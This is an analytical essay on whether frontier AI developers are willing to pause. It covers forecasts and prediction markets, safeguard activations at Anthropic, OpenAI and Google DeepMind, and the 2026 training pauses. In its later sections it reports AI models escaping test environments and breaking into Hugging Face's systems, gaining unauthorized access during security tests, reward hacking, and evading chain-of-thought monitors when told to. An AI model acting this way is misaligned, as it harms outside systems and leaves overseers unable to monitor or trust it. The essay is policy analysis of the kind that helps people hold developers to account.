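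A developer could also move the price in a market with few traders. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* shows that a Kalshi question on that subject had attracted about $5,000 of trading in total by early June 2026, and $4 in the previous day. A company that wanted to look more willing to pause could have raised the price with very little money.

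Forecasters can avoid most of these effects by sealing their predictions. They publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the text, which reveals nothing about its contents, and release the text after the event so anyone can check that it matches. Sealing a forecast prevents the company from reacting to it but also prevents regulators from using it as an early warning, so it makes sense to seal some forecasts and publish others.

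### What people have predicted about pauses

In September 2023, Metaculus, a forecasting site where users compete for accuracy instead of money, opened one of the earliest questions about pauses. Jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because the company had detected dangerous capabilities. The question resolved as no for all three.

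Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) covered training runs above a certain size and had a deadline at the end of 2025. Under its rules, which Manifold quotes on its copy of the question, a pause of any length would have counted. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) covered a joint commitment by companies to constrain their models' capabilities. The other questions in the table have later deadlines.

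| Question | Forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One of three developers announces a pause of all large training runs before 2026 (Metaculus) | 5% at first, then 2.5%, then 0.1% in late 2025 | No such announcement |
| Three or more developers jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 (Metaculus) | 10%, later 0.5% | No such statement |
| Anthropic's 2023 security commitments cause a pause of a month or more (Manifold) | 35% early on, later 11%, about 0% by April 2026 | Anthropic replaced its pause commitment in February 2026 |
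| Any of four developers pauses any AI training or research for safety reasons before 2027 (ClearMarket) | 10% in June 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer |

The forecasters who gave low probabilities for 2024 and 2025 scored well, but their success shows very little about the companies, because none of these questions separated the chance of a trigger from the chance that a pause would follow it. One forecaster could give 5% because they thought a trigger was 5% likely and a pause was certain to follow. Another could give 5% because they thought a trigger was 50% likely and a pause only 10% likely to follow. Both would have received the same score, even though the second had far less trust in the companies.

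The last row is the clearest miss, since a forecast of 10% receives a penalty of 0.81 when the event happens. But the question was very easy to satisfy. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract terms cover a pause in work on "any model" or "any other AI research," set no minimum length, and count the developers' own announcements as a source. A company that stopped one minor experiment for an afternoon and cited safety would meet them.

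Habryka's question was much narrower. Anthropic stopped some training that summer, but this didn't help those who had bet on yes, because the company was responding to a security incident and its 2023 commitments didn't require the stop. An optimist about Anthropic could therefore be right on Kalshi and wrong on Manifold in the same year.

The Manifold market *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, which covers the period before 2027, stood at 25% with three traders. It applies to companies with a market capitalization above $100 billion or revenue above $50 billion. Privately held developers have no market capitalization in the ordinary sense, so traders could disagree about whether the most relevant companies count.

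Written predictions without numbers could be only partly tested because they were vague. An online critic of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the company's policy didn't strictly require it to pause, and that it probably wouldn't pause to wait for sufficient safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment, which bore out the critic's skepticism about the policy. The pause that summer is harder to count for or against the prediction, because the prediction concerned dangerous capabilities and the pause followed a security incident.

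### Who should do the forecasting

Outside experts have the fewest conflicts of interest but also the least information. They can read frameworks, track revisions and follow the competition, but they don't know how much cash a company has set aside or how its chief executive reacts to bad news. They also tend to read the same documents and talk to one another, so a panel of 30 may hold far fewer than 30 independent opinions.

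The main advantage of markets is that they pay people to correct prices they think are wrong, but this depends on having enough money and traders. Insider trading is also a problem. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a listing of the Kalshi question, bars trading by employees of the organizations that serve as sources for the result and by anyone with important nonpublic information. Polymarket (2026) announced updated insider trading rules that March. The bans are sensible, since an executive could otherwise bet on a pause and then order one, but they exclude the people who know most.

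Play-money markets have sometimes accidentally let insiders trade. *A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement* describes how insiders traded on a question about a public warning that the Center for AI Safety was preparing in 2023, and revealed the warning before it was published.

An anonymous survey would be a better way to reach employees. An outside organization could verify where people work, send each of them a single-use link, and publish only the distribution of answers for groups large enough that no one could be identified. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of frontier developers, gives some reason to think they would respond. A copy of the signatory list from July 28 has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Of the total, 267 chose to stay anonymous. Signatories did not have to give probabilities, but they are among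 the people the survey would need to reach.

Employees can also be wrong about their own company. In 2023, Hubinger saw a reasonable chance that Anthropic's security commitments would lead it to pause scaling, and the price on that question later fell to almost nothing. People who join a company because they believe in its promises are likely to overestimate how firm those promises are. An employee survey would be most informative if employees thought a pause unlikely, since they have little reason to understate their employer's willingness.

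A developer that forecasts its own behavior controls the result. If OpenAI published a 95% chance that it would pause at the next Critical threshold, the forecast would mostly be a promise, and a developer unwilling to pause could publish the same number. If it then didn't pause, it would receive a penalty of 0.90, which would matter only if someone important were tracking its score. Tying the score to a deposit would help a little. With a $100 million deposit, the developer would forfeit about $90 million, which is still small compared with the value of a lead over rivals.

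A low self-forecast would be much more revealing than a high one. A company would attract criticism for admitting to only a 30% chance of pausing, so observers could probably believe the figure. Self-forecasts also let a company express honest doubt, which a promise doesn't. A lawyer who would strike out "we will pause" might accept "we think it 60% likely that we would".

Asking all four groups the same question on the same day would be most useful. If a company gave 90%, its staff 40% and outsiders 35%, the gap would be worth investigating long before any trigger came.

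### What the European code asks developers to forecast

The European Union already requires some forecasting from developers that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice. For each major risk, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

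METR's template gives one possible format for a forecast. The developer fills in the probability that it will pass its current highest tier within a certain number of months, and the dates by which it thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it will have done so. The stated purpose is to get safeguards ready in time.

These estimates cover when the company might reach a risk tier, but not what it would do next. The template includes a pledge not to proceed while risks are unacceptable, but gives no probability that the company would keep it. The EU's AI Office could ask the company to add to each estimate the chance that it would stop training for at least 30 days if it reached the tier without adequate safeguards.

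The half that exists can still help people writing questions, who could focus on the tiers that developers expect to reach soon and so have fewer questions voided. It also provides a check on the developers. If a company gives a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within a year, three years in a row, and reaches a new tier each time, it is either bad at forecasting its own progress or reluctant to admit how close the next obligation is. The AI Office receives the full documents, while the public may see only summaries, so officials can score the forecasts better than outsiders can.

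### Disagreement and hindsight

Until a question resolves, the forecasts on it measure what observers believe about a developer. They are still useful, particularly for showing where observers disagree. Two officials might argue for months about whether a company is "serious about safety." If both then give an 80% chance that it would pause for a week, but one gives 60% for six months and the other 10%, they can move on from its sincerity to whether its finances would allow a long pause.

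Writing down a numerical forecast also protects against hindsight bias. After Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, people disagreed about what had been expected. In the discussion of his 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky recalled expecting from the start that such policies would change dramatically. A commenter doubted that most people would have predicted the removal of the if-then commitments. A 2023 survey of people's expectations would have settled the question.

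Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote after the change that he had been right to call the policy empty. One reader searched for a written prediction and found none. Someone else remembered him loudly making several predictions to more than 30 people at an event in 2024. Those who heard him had reason to give him credit, but everyone else had to rely on a two-year-old recollection.

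Another critic did better in April 2026, by promising to admit being wrong publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Anthropic paused some training a few months later. The promise didn't specify how many days the pause had to last or how much money it had to cost, so the critic and the company's defenders can each decide for themselves whether the pause met its conditions.

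## What have lower-tier safeguard activations shown?

Developers reach lower thresholds more often than the triggers for a pause, so observers can see sooner how they respond. At these lower levels, a company that adds safeguards can usually keep training a model and release it. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models under stronger safeguards, Google DeepMind announced that its models were getting close to needing them, and Anthropic withheld a model it considered too good at hacking.

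An activation can act as a rehearsal for a pause because much of the process is the same. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, decided whether a model might have crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They would have made the same judgments before a pause, using evidence from the same evaluators. Unlike in most drills, the model and the possible danger are real, and a product team is waiting to launch. The main difference is that an activation might add a few percent to the cost of running the model, while a pause might mean months of lost progress.

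### Anthropic's ASL-3 activation

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Its framework required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In one test, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and participants who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

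In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it was acting as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it wasn't sure that it had. The decision was less voluntary than "precaution" suggests, because Anthropic had promised to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below. But Anthropic judged the evidence itself, and the results were unclear enough that a company looking for an excuse not to act could have found one. Nine months later, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic's readiness to act on ambiguous results is probably the best evidence of willingness in this case.

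The safeguards against misuse relied on classifiers, which are separate language models that screen requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also set up slower monitoring that could catch what the classifiers missed, paid outsiders to report ways around them, and exempted some vetted organizations.

Other safeguards protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights, and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. In its framework, Anthropic had expected that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security, and 5.2% did.

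There is no sign that the activation delayed the launch. Anthropic had described its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it decided to have stronger protections for its next top model whether or not that model turned out to need them. This was good planning, but it meant executives probably never had to choose between the safeguards and the launch date.

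The classifiers' running costs seem to have been modest. An early research version, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. By the time of the launch, Anthropic called the overhead "moderate." In *The Adolescence of Technology*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion running its models would spend about $50 million of that on classifiers. Anthropic also had to deal with mistakenly blocked harmless requests and demands on its staff. It later described the overall costs as "reasonable."

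Anthropic decided whether it met its own standard without needing outside approval. Auditors had reviewed an early design of the security controls and suggested improvements, and hired hackers looked for weaknesses. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### A late change to the security standard

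Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed that standard. In version 2.1 of its framework, it had promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. It defined them as people who have access to systems that process model weights or can request it temporarily. Anthropic could now meet the standard even if one of these people could steal the model.

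The change mattered because the security standard, unlike the standard for preventing misuse, could have led to a pause. If Anthropic had needed ASL-3 security and lacked it, it would have had to pause training of any model at least as capable as Opus 4 until that security was in place. It could have kept training without the classifiers meant to prevent misuse.

One reading is that Anthropic corrected a mistake about scope. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat depended on large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak (tricking a model past its safeguards) than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them from the security standard made little difference to the risk. ASL-3 security would also apply to a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, but the main worry in that case was sabotage by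 the AI itself. Anthropic published and explained the new wording before the launch, calling it "a minor revision."

Karnofsky gives this reading some support. He recalls that people disagreed about the company's goal. Some thought that even technical employees with authorized access to the weights shouldn't be able to steal them, while others thought the standard had never been that strict. A company that discovers such a disagreement should settle it in writing.

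The other reading is that Anthropic lowered the standard in order to meet it. Karnofsky also wrote that the stricter goal would have been unrealistic in the time available. If so, Anthropic could have kept that goal only by delaying something or relying on temporary measures.

Critics pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many people the new wording excluded. In a later online argument, one critic put the number at 50 to 100 on the natural reading, but at 2,000 to 3,000 if it included staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. Criminals also often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a system that is weak against insiders may be weak against outside criminals too. ASL-3 security was also supposed to be enough until models reached the next level, when they would be much more valuable to steal.

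In March 2025, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define its tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published on the day of the activation, criticized the company for abandoning such promises.

Anthropic hasn't published enough information to show whether it ever broke its own rules. If it concluded before May 14 that it couldn't rule out that the threshold had been reached, it had to meet the old standard or put equally protective interim measures in place. It may have done so, but the activation report gives neither the date of that conclusion nor the state of the company's security at the time.

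Anthropic may have been right that insiders mattered little to this threat, and may still have changed the wording when it did because it was about to miss the standard. The scope argument is reasonable for a model like Opus 4 but weaker for its more capable successors. Suppose that 30% of developers who are willing to pause, and 50% of those who are not, would make such a change just before a launch. An observer who was 40% confident that Anthropic was willing to pause would then drop to about 29%. If Anthropic had instead kept the old wording and held Opus 4 back for a month, the observer would have had good reason to become more confident.

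### The other cases

The table compares the ASL-3 activation with four later cases. None of the companies needed an outsider's approval to go ahead.

| Case | Finding | Response | Known delay | Known cost | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (May 2025) | Couldn't rule out help with weapons | Classifiers and security controls | None | Close to 5% of running costs for some models | Auditors, hired hackers |
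| OpenAI, High in biology (from June 2025) | Couldn't rule out help for novices | Monitoring and account bans | About three weeks for one free model | Undisclosed | Government institutes, biology experts |
| Google DeepMind, early warnings (2025) | Close to thresholds but below them | More testing, faster work on safeguards | None | Undisclosed | Some outside testing |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity (February 2026) | Couldn't rule out High capability | Monitoring and vetted access | Some developers waited | Undisclosed | A watchdog group disputed compliance |
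| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Unusually strong hacking ability | Access for selected partners only | Nine weeks until a similar model's general release | Lost sales, amount undisclosed | Partners' use, a review of public evidence |

#### OpenAI and biology

In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The next month, it applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. Like Anthropic, it did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a slower model, which decided whether to block the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards before the launch, and OpenAI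 fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about.

The launch went ahead, so the case is better evidence of OpenAI's preparation than of its willingness to stop. A less noticed decision that July is more informative. Sam Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone could download, saying that it needed more safety tests and that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were out. He gave no new date. Researchers then deliberately trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it and found that it still fell short of High. OpenAI released it on August 5.

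OpenAI accepted a real delay before knowing how long it would last. But the model was free, so the company gave up little direct income. OpenAI had also postponed the model a month earlier for reasons unrelated to safety, which makes it harder to know whether it would otherwise have been ready in July.

#### OpenAI and cybersecurity

OpenAI also prepared early for High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' success rate on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company then planned as though each new model could reach High, the level at which a model can build working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins.

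GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on February 5, 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again without being certain that the model had reached that level. The company monitored use of the model, sent some suspicious requests to a weaker one, and offered vetted security professionals fuller access. It also initially withheld direct access from outside software developers.

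The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without all the safeguards its framework required. The safeguards in question concerned misalignment, the possibility that a model would pursue aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

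OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, since a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to do damage. But the company relied on indirect tests of that ability, and it explained the narrower meaning only when it released a model that the broader one would have covered. Critics thought the original text was clear. If OpenAI had clarified the rule a year earlier, or delayed the launch while it did so, the episode would count much less against it.

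Anthropic's change in May 2025 was similar. In both cases, a company that might have failed to meet a requirement on launch day narrowed the requirement and launched. Each had a reasonable argument for doing so, but neither is known to have postponed a launch to meet the stricter version.

#### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its thresholds to get a warning before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert level for cybersecurity, and a version called Deep Think reached the one for knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that neither model had crossed the corresponding threshold. It promised more frequent testing in response to the cybersecurity alert, sped up its work on safeguards, and released both models.

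These findings are weak evidence of willingness to pause because acting on them required so little. A developer unwilling to pause could still announce an early warning and gain a reputation for candor. Late disclosure also made the findings harder to check. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later.

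#### Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Partners with access included large technology companies and organizations that maintain important software. Amodei later said the model had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser alone.

Anthropic's framework had no threshold for hacking that required it to withhold the model, and the company acknowledged that the framework hadn't dictated the decision. Withholding the model was therefore not strictly a safeguard activation, and it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic keeps its promises when they become inconvenient. But it comes closer to testing willingness than the ASL-3 case did, because the company voluntarily gave up general sales of a finished product.

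How much Anthropic gave up by withholding the model is unclear, though Amodei has said it hurt the company commercially. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so a few weeks of general sales might have been worth a lot. The company also promised partners up to $100 million in free use.

Restricting access also had commercial benefits, as Altman implied when he complained about "fear-based marketing". Anthropic got publicity and closer ties with some of the largest buyers of software, who would have to pay once their free use ran out. If it didn't have enough chips to offer such a large model to everyone, it also gave up less by waiting. But there was evidence that the danger was real. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws,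 about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had therefore kept this class of model off the general market for nine weeks. It kept developing new models during that time, so the delay reduced its sales without slowing its development work.

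### What the activations leave untested

In the ASL-3 case and the two High cases, the safeguards made launch possible, so even a developer unwilling to pause would have had good reason to build them. Suppose 95% of willing developers and 80% of unwilling ones would have the safeguards ready on time. An observer who thought there was a 40% chance that a company was willing to pause would raise that estimate to only about 44% after seeing it meet the deadline.

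The activations are better evidence of ability than of willingness. According to Karnofsky, engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them running cheaply, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners who sold access to the models had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same protection without something very like its framework, though he isn't sure it was worth the effort. A company that can get so many departments to cooperate on a safeguard could probably get them to cooperate on a halt, if its leaders ordered one.

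Karnofsky also felt the incentive Williams and Freund described to avoid declaring a threshold crossed. He reported "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models hadn't reached the next level up, where the framework would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but his account is firsthand evidence that its readiness to act on uncertain results in May 2025 might not have carried over to a threshold with heavier consequences. This is one employee's impression, though he had little reason to invent a weakness in his own employer's process.

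Anthropic had a lot of room for judgment in applying its thresholds. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. In May 2025, similar doubts about weapons had led it to activate the safeguards. The contrast is less damaging because Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which was much of what crossing the threshold would have required, so it had little to gain from finding that the model had not crossed it.

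Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's ASL-3 activation, expected no long pause to follow from it. He wrote in February 2026 that he didn't believe any frontier developer would unilaterally pause or significantly slow its work because of a policy like Anthropic's. He also thought Anthropic shouldn't commit to doing so, which may have influenced his prediction. Still, his involvement in the activation gives outsiders reason to be cautious about treating it as a sign of a long pause.

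### What would make an activation a better rehearsal

An activation would be most useful if the safeguards were late. For example, a company might find in March that its new model needs stronger protection that won't be ready until May, while a rival is about to release a similar model. If 70% of developers willing to pause would wait the two months, and only 15% of unwilling ones would, then seeing the company wait would raise an observer's estimate that it is willing from 40% to about 76%. These percentages are invented, but the contrast with an activation where the safeguards are ready on time doesn't depend on their exact values. Two months would still be much shorter than some pauses might need to be, so the stakes gap would remain.

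Anthropic was right to start early, and penalizing it for having the safeguards ready would reward bad planning. But a smooth launch is little evidence of whether a company is willing to pause. Observers should watch for cases where preparation fails, which will probably become more common if capabilities keep improving faster than safeguards.

A delay counts only if the requirement stays the same while the company is trying to meet it. A developer could freeze the wording of its safeguards when it starts testing a model and apply any weaker version only to the next model. Under that rule, Anthropic would probably have had to judge Opus 4 by the older insider standard, and OpenAI would have had to settle the meaning of its misalignment clause before it started testing GPT-5.3-Codex. If the old wording was a mistake, the company could still ask an outside reviewer for an exception and publish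 the answer.

Outsiders also need a record of dates. A short log could show when evaluators gave their warning, when executives accepted the finding, when each safeguard was ready, and what launch date the company had planned before the warning. A company could invent that planned date afterward to present an ordinary engineering delay as a sacrifice for safety, so it should give the date to an auditor in advance. It could also show the auditor an estimate of lost sales, which it might reasonably not want to publish.

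An activation is most like a pause when it interrupts training as well as release. Anthropic's 2025 framework provided for this, since Anthropic would have had to stop work on equally capable models if it missed the security standard. OpenAI's High level mostly restricts release, while a Critical finding, like the one on Astra, also restricts development.

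## What did the training pauses of 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training of their newest models, so outsiders can now examine real pauses as well as rehearsals. OpenAI paused some training after a security incident in July, then stopped more work in August because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Only the August stops directly relate to the promise in its framework, but news reports often treated the whole episode as one pause.

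### OpenAI from July to September

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra played no part in the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company responded by isolating the weights of the model mainly responsible, moving staff to security and safety work, and delaying its frontier RL runs.

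| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| After July 21 | Paused some RL training for two weeks | Incident |
| August 7 | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and stopped Astra work that didn't meet new security controls | Framework |
| August 18 | Announced that the two-week pause had taken place and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold | Both |
| August 28 | Restarted a large RL run | Both |
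| September 1 | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Framework |
| September 3 | Released Astra with a system card | Framework |

The incident led to the two-week pause. By July 30, a week before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, Sam Altman had said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had paused "certain frontier training," including some for Astra, for two weeks after the incident. It didn't give exact dates, but if the pause began within a few days of July 21, it would have ended in the first week of August, around the time of the Astra finding.

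The pause was also partial. OpenAI said it covered RL training on its latest models intended for release. The company did not announce a pause in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and it kept working on its products.

The pauses that began on August 7 followed from the framework. OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced strict controls for training and testing after the Hugging Face incident, then strengthened them once it thought Astra might be Critical.

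The delay to OpenAI's largest planned RL run is harder to attribute to one cause. The company counted the delay to its frontier RL runs as a response to the incident, but the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so the framework would have required stronger safeguards for them anyway. OpenAI restarted a large run 38 days after it disclosed the incident and 21 days after the Astra finding. It had called the run "planned" in August, so it may have postponed a new run rather than interrupted one in progress. That would have been an easier decision because it didn't require abandoning half-finished work.

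Press coverage blurred these distinctions. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) attributed both the two-week pause and the longer hold to the breach. OpenAI contributed to the confusion by presenting both causes together on August 18. According to Fortune, it told reporters that day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." That remark was about the safeguards, so it doesn't contradict the company's later account of why it paused. The framework didn't yet apply at the time of the two-week pause, so that pause doesn't show OpenAI keeping the promise it made there.

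### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI never announced a complete halt to Astra. It published its new controls together with the August 7 finding, stopped the work that fell short of them, and let the rest continue. This is a defensible reading of the framework, since OpenAI had by then specified at least some of the safeguards. But on the same reading, a company that specifies its controls in advance never has to stop all work on a model.

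The timing of the formal designation was also convenient for OpenAI. It declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, two days before Astra's release. A developer unwilling to pause would also prefer to make the finding official only when it no longer prevented a launch. In OpenAI's favor, it had applied the stricter controls since August 7 instead of waiting until it was certain of the finding.

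The August 7 finding is the best evidence of willingness in OpenAI's case. The threshold was worded so loosely that OpenAI could probably have concluded that Astra fell just short. Instead it announced the finding the day after reaching it, and told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). mtslive's *OpenAI paces the frontier* notes that OpenAI had held back finished models before, including the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 for seven months, but had never announced limits on further training.

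Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it in a simulation based on the July incident, using the hardest tasks from the test its models had been taking. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of these tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

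Less reassuringly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had strengthened that summer, so this finding could have justified a longer delay. OpenAI disclosed the problem and released the model, pointing out that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

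### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic disclosed its own interruptions on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some had occurred months before the summer's incidents.

In February, during the RL run for Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing its task as intended. The model was writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model saved three days earlier, changed the training tasks, and resumed. This was more a correction than a pause. Three days of training is little to lose for a model that doesn't cheat, and a company that cared only about product quality might well have done the same.

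In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. An RL environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the system, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and reinstated those only after fixing them. Anthropic didn't say that it stopped training while changes to the environments were frozen, so this shouldn't be called a month-long training pause.

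Anthropic also began a company-wide security effort that month. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off pretraining and RL, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If an engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, three months of work by 150 engineers cost about $19 million, and the delayed features may have been worth much more. The effort shows that Anthropic's leaders could redirect a large part of the company without a public scandal. But the work largely protected Anthropic's own systems and models from theft, which a developer unwilling to pause would also want to do.

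The summer interruption comes closest to a pause in the ordinary sense. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests that an outside partner had built. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused "higher-risk" RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks.

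Nolan described this as a pause in the training of unreleased models, which is broader than Anthropic's wording. A company can remove its riskiest environments from a run and continue with the others. But Anthropic wrote on August 31 that "the majority of RL has resumed," which suggests it had stopped a good deal of it. Anthropic gave no figure for the share of training affected.

### The mid-August statement

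On August 14, Anthropic argued that it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the contrast with OpenAI's announcement four days later a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. However, Anthropic had probably already paused some of its own RL environments by then.

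The two positions are compatible. The August 14 argument was about whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models called for a general pause. The partial pauses gave the company time to add monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (the sealed systems in which models run), according to its statement to Axios in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The risk report was also out of date, since it covered events only up to July 15, before either company had disclosed an incident, as thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

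But someone reading the news in mid-August would have concluded that OpenAI had paused and Anthropic hadn't. Anthropic didn't correct that impression for about two weeks, which would be odd if it had paused mainly for publicity.

### The two pauses compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Some RL training on models intended for release, the largest planned RL run, and Astra work that didn't meet new controls | Higher-risk RL environments and cybersecurity tests on unreleased models |
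| How long | Two weeks for the first pause; until August 28 for a large run; longer for some smaller runs | Several weeks for most RL; longer for some high-risk environments |
| Known cost | "Great cost and delays," with no figure | No figure |
| Disclosure | Astra finding at once; details of the two-week pause after it ended | After most of the work had resumed |
| What permitted a restart | New security and safety requirements, applied to each workload | New monitoring, and manual review of some environments |
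| Outside checking | METR and Redwood Research examined the incident | METR agreed to examine the incidents |

Neither company published enough information to measure what it gave up by pausing. Outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the breach, but that doesn't include the cost of the pause itself. For scale, leaving 20,000 chips idle for two weeks at $3 an hour each would cost about $20 million. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many chips its pause affected, or how many it moved to other work.

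Lost time probably mattered more than idle chips, but the evidence on how much time was lost is mixed. Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal," as Forkast reported. But Altman said the pause would affect releases "further out" and that OpenAI still expected to ship great models soon. The Rundown AI's *Pacing comes to the AI frontier* concluded that safety hadn't yet hurt the timing of a launch.

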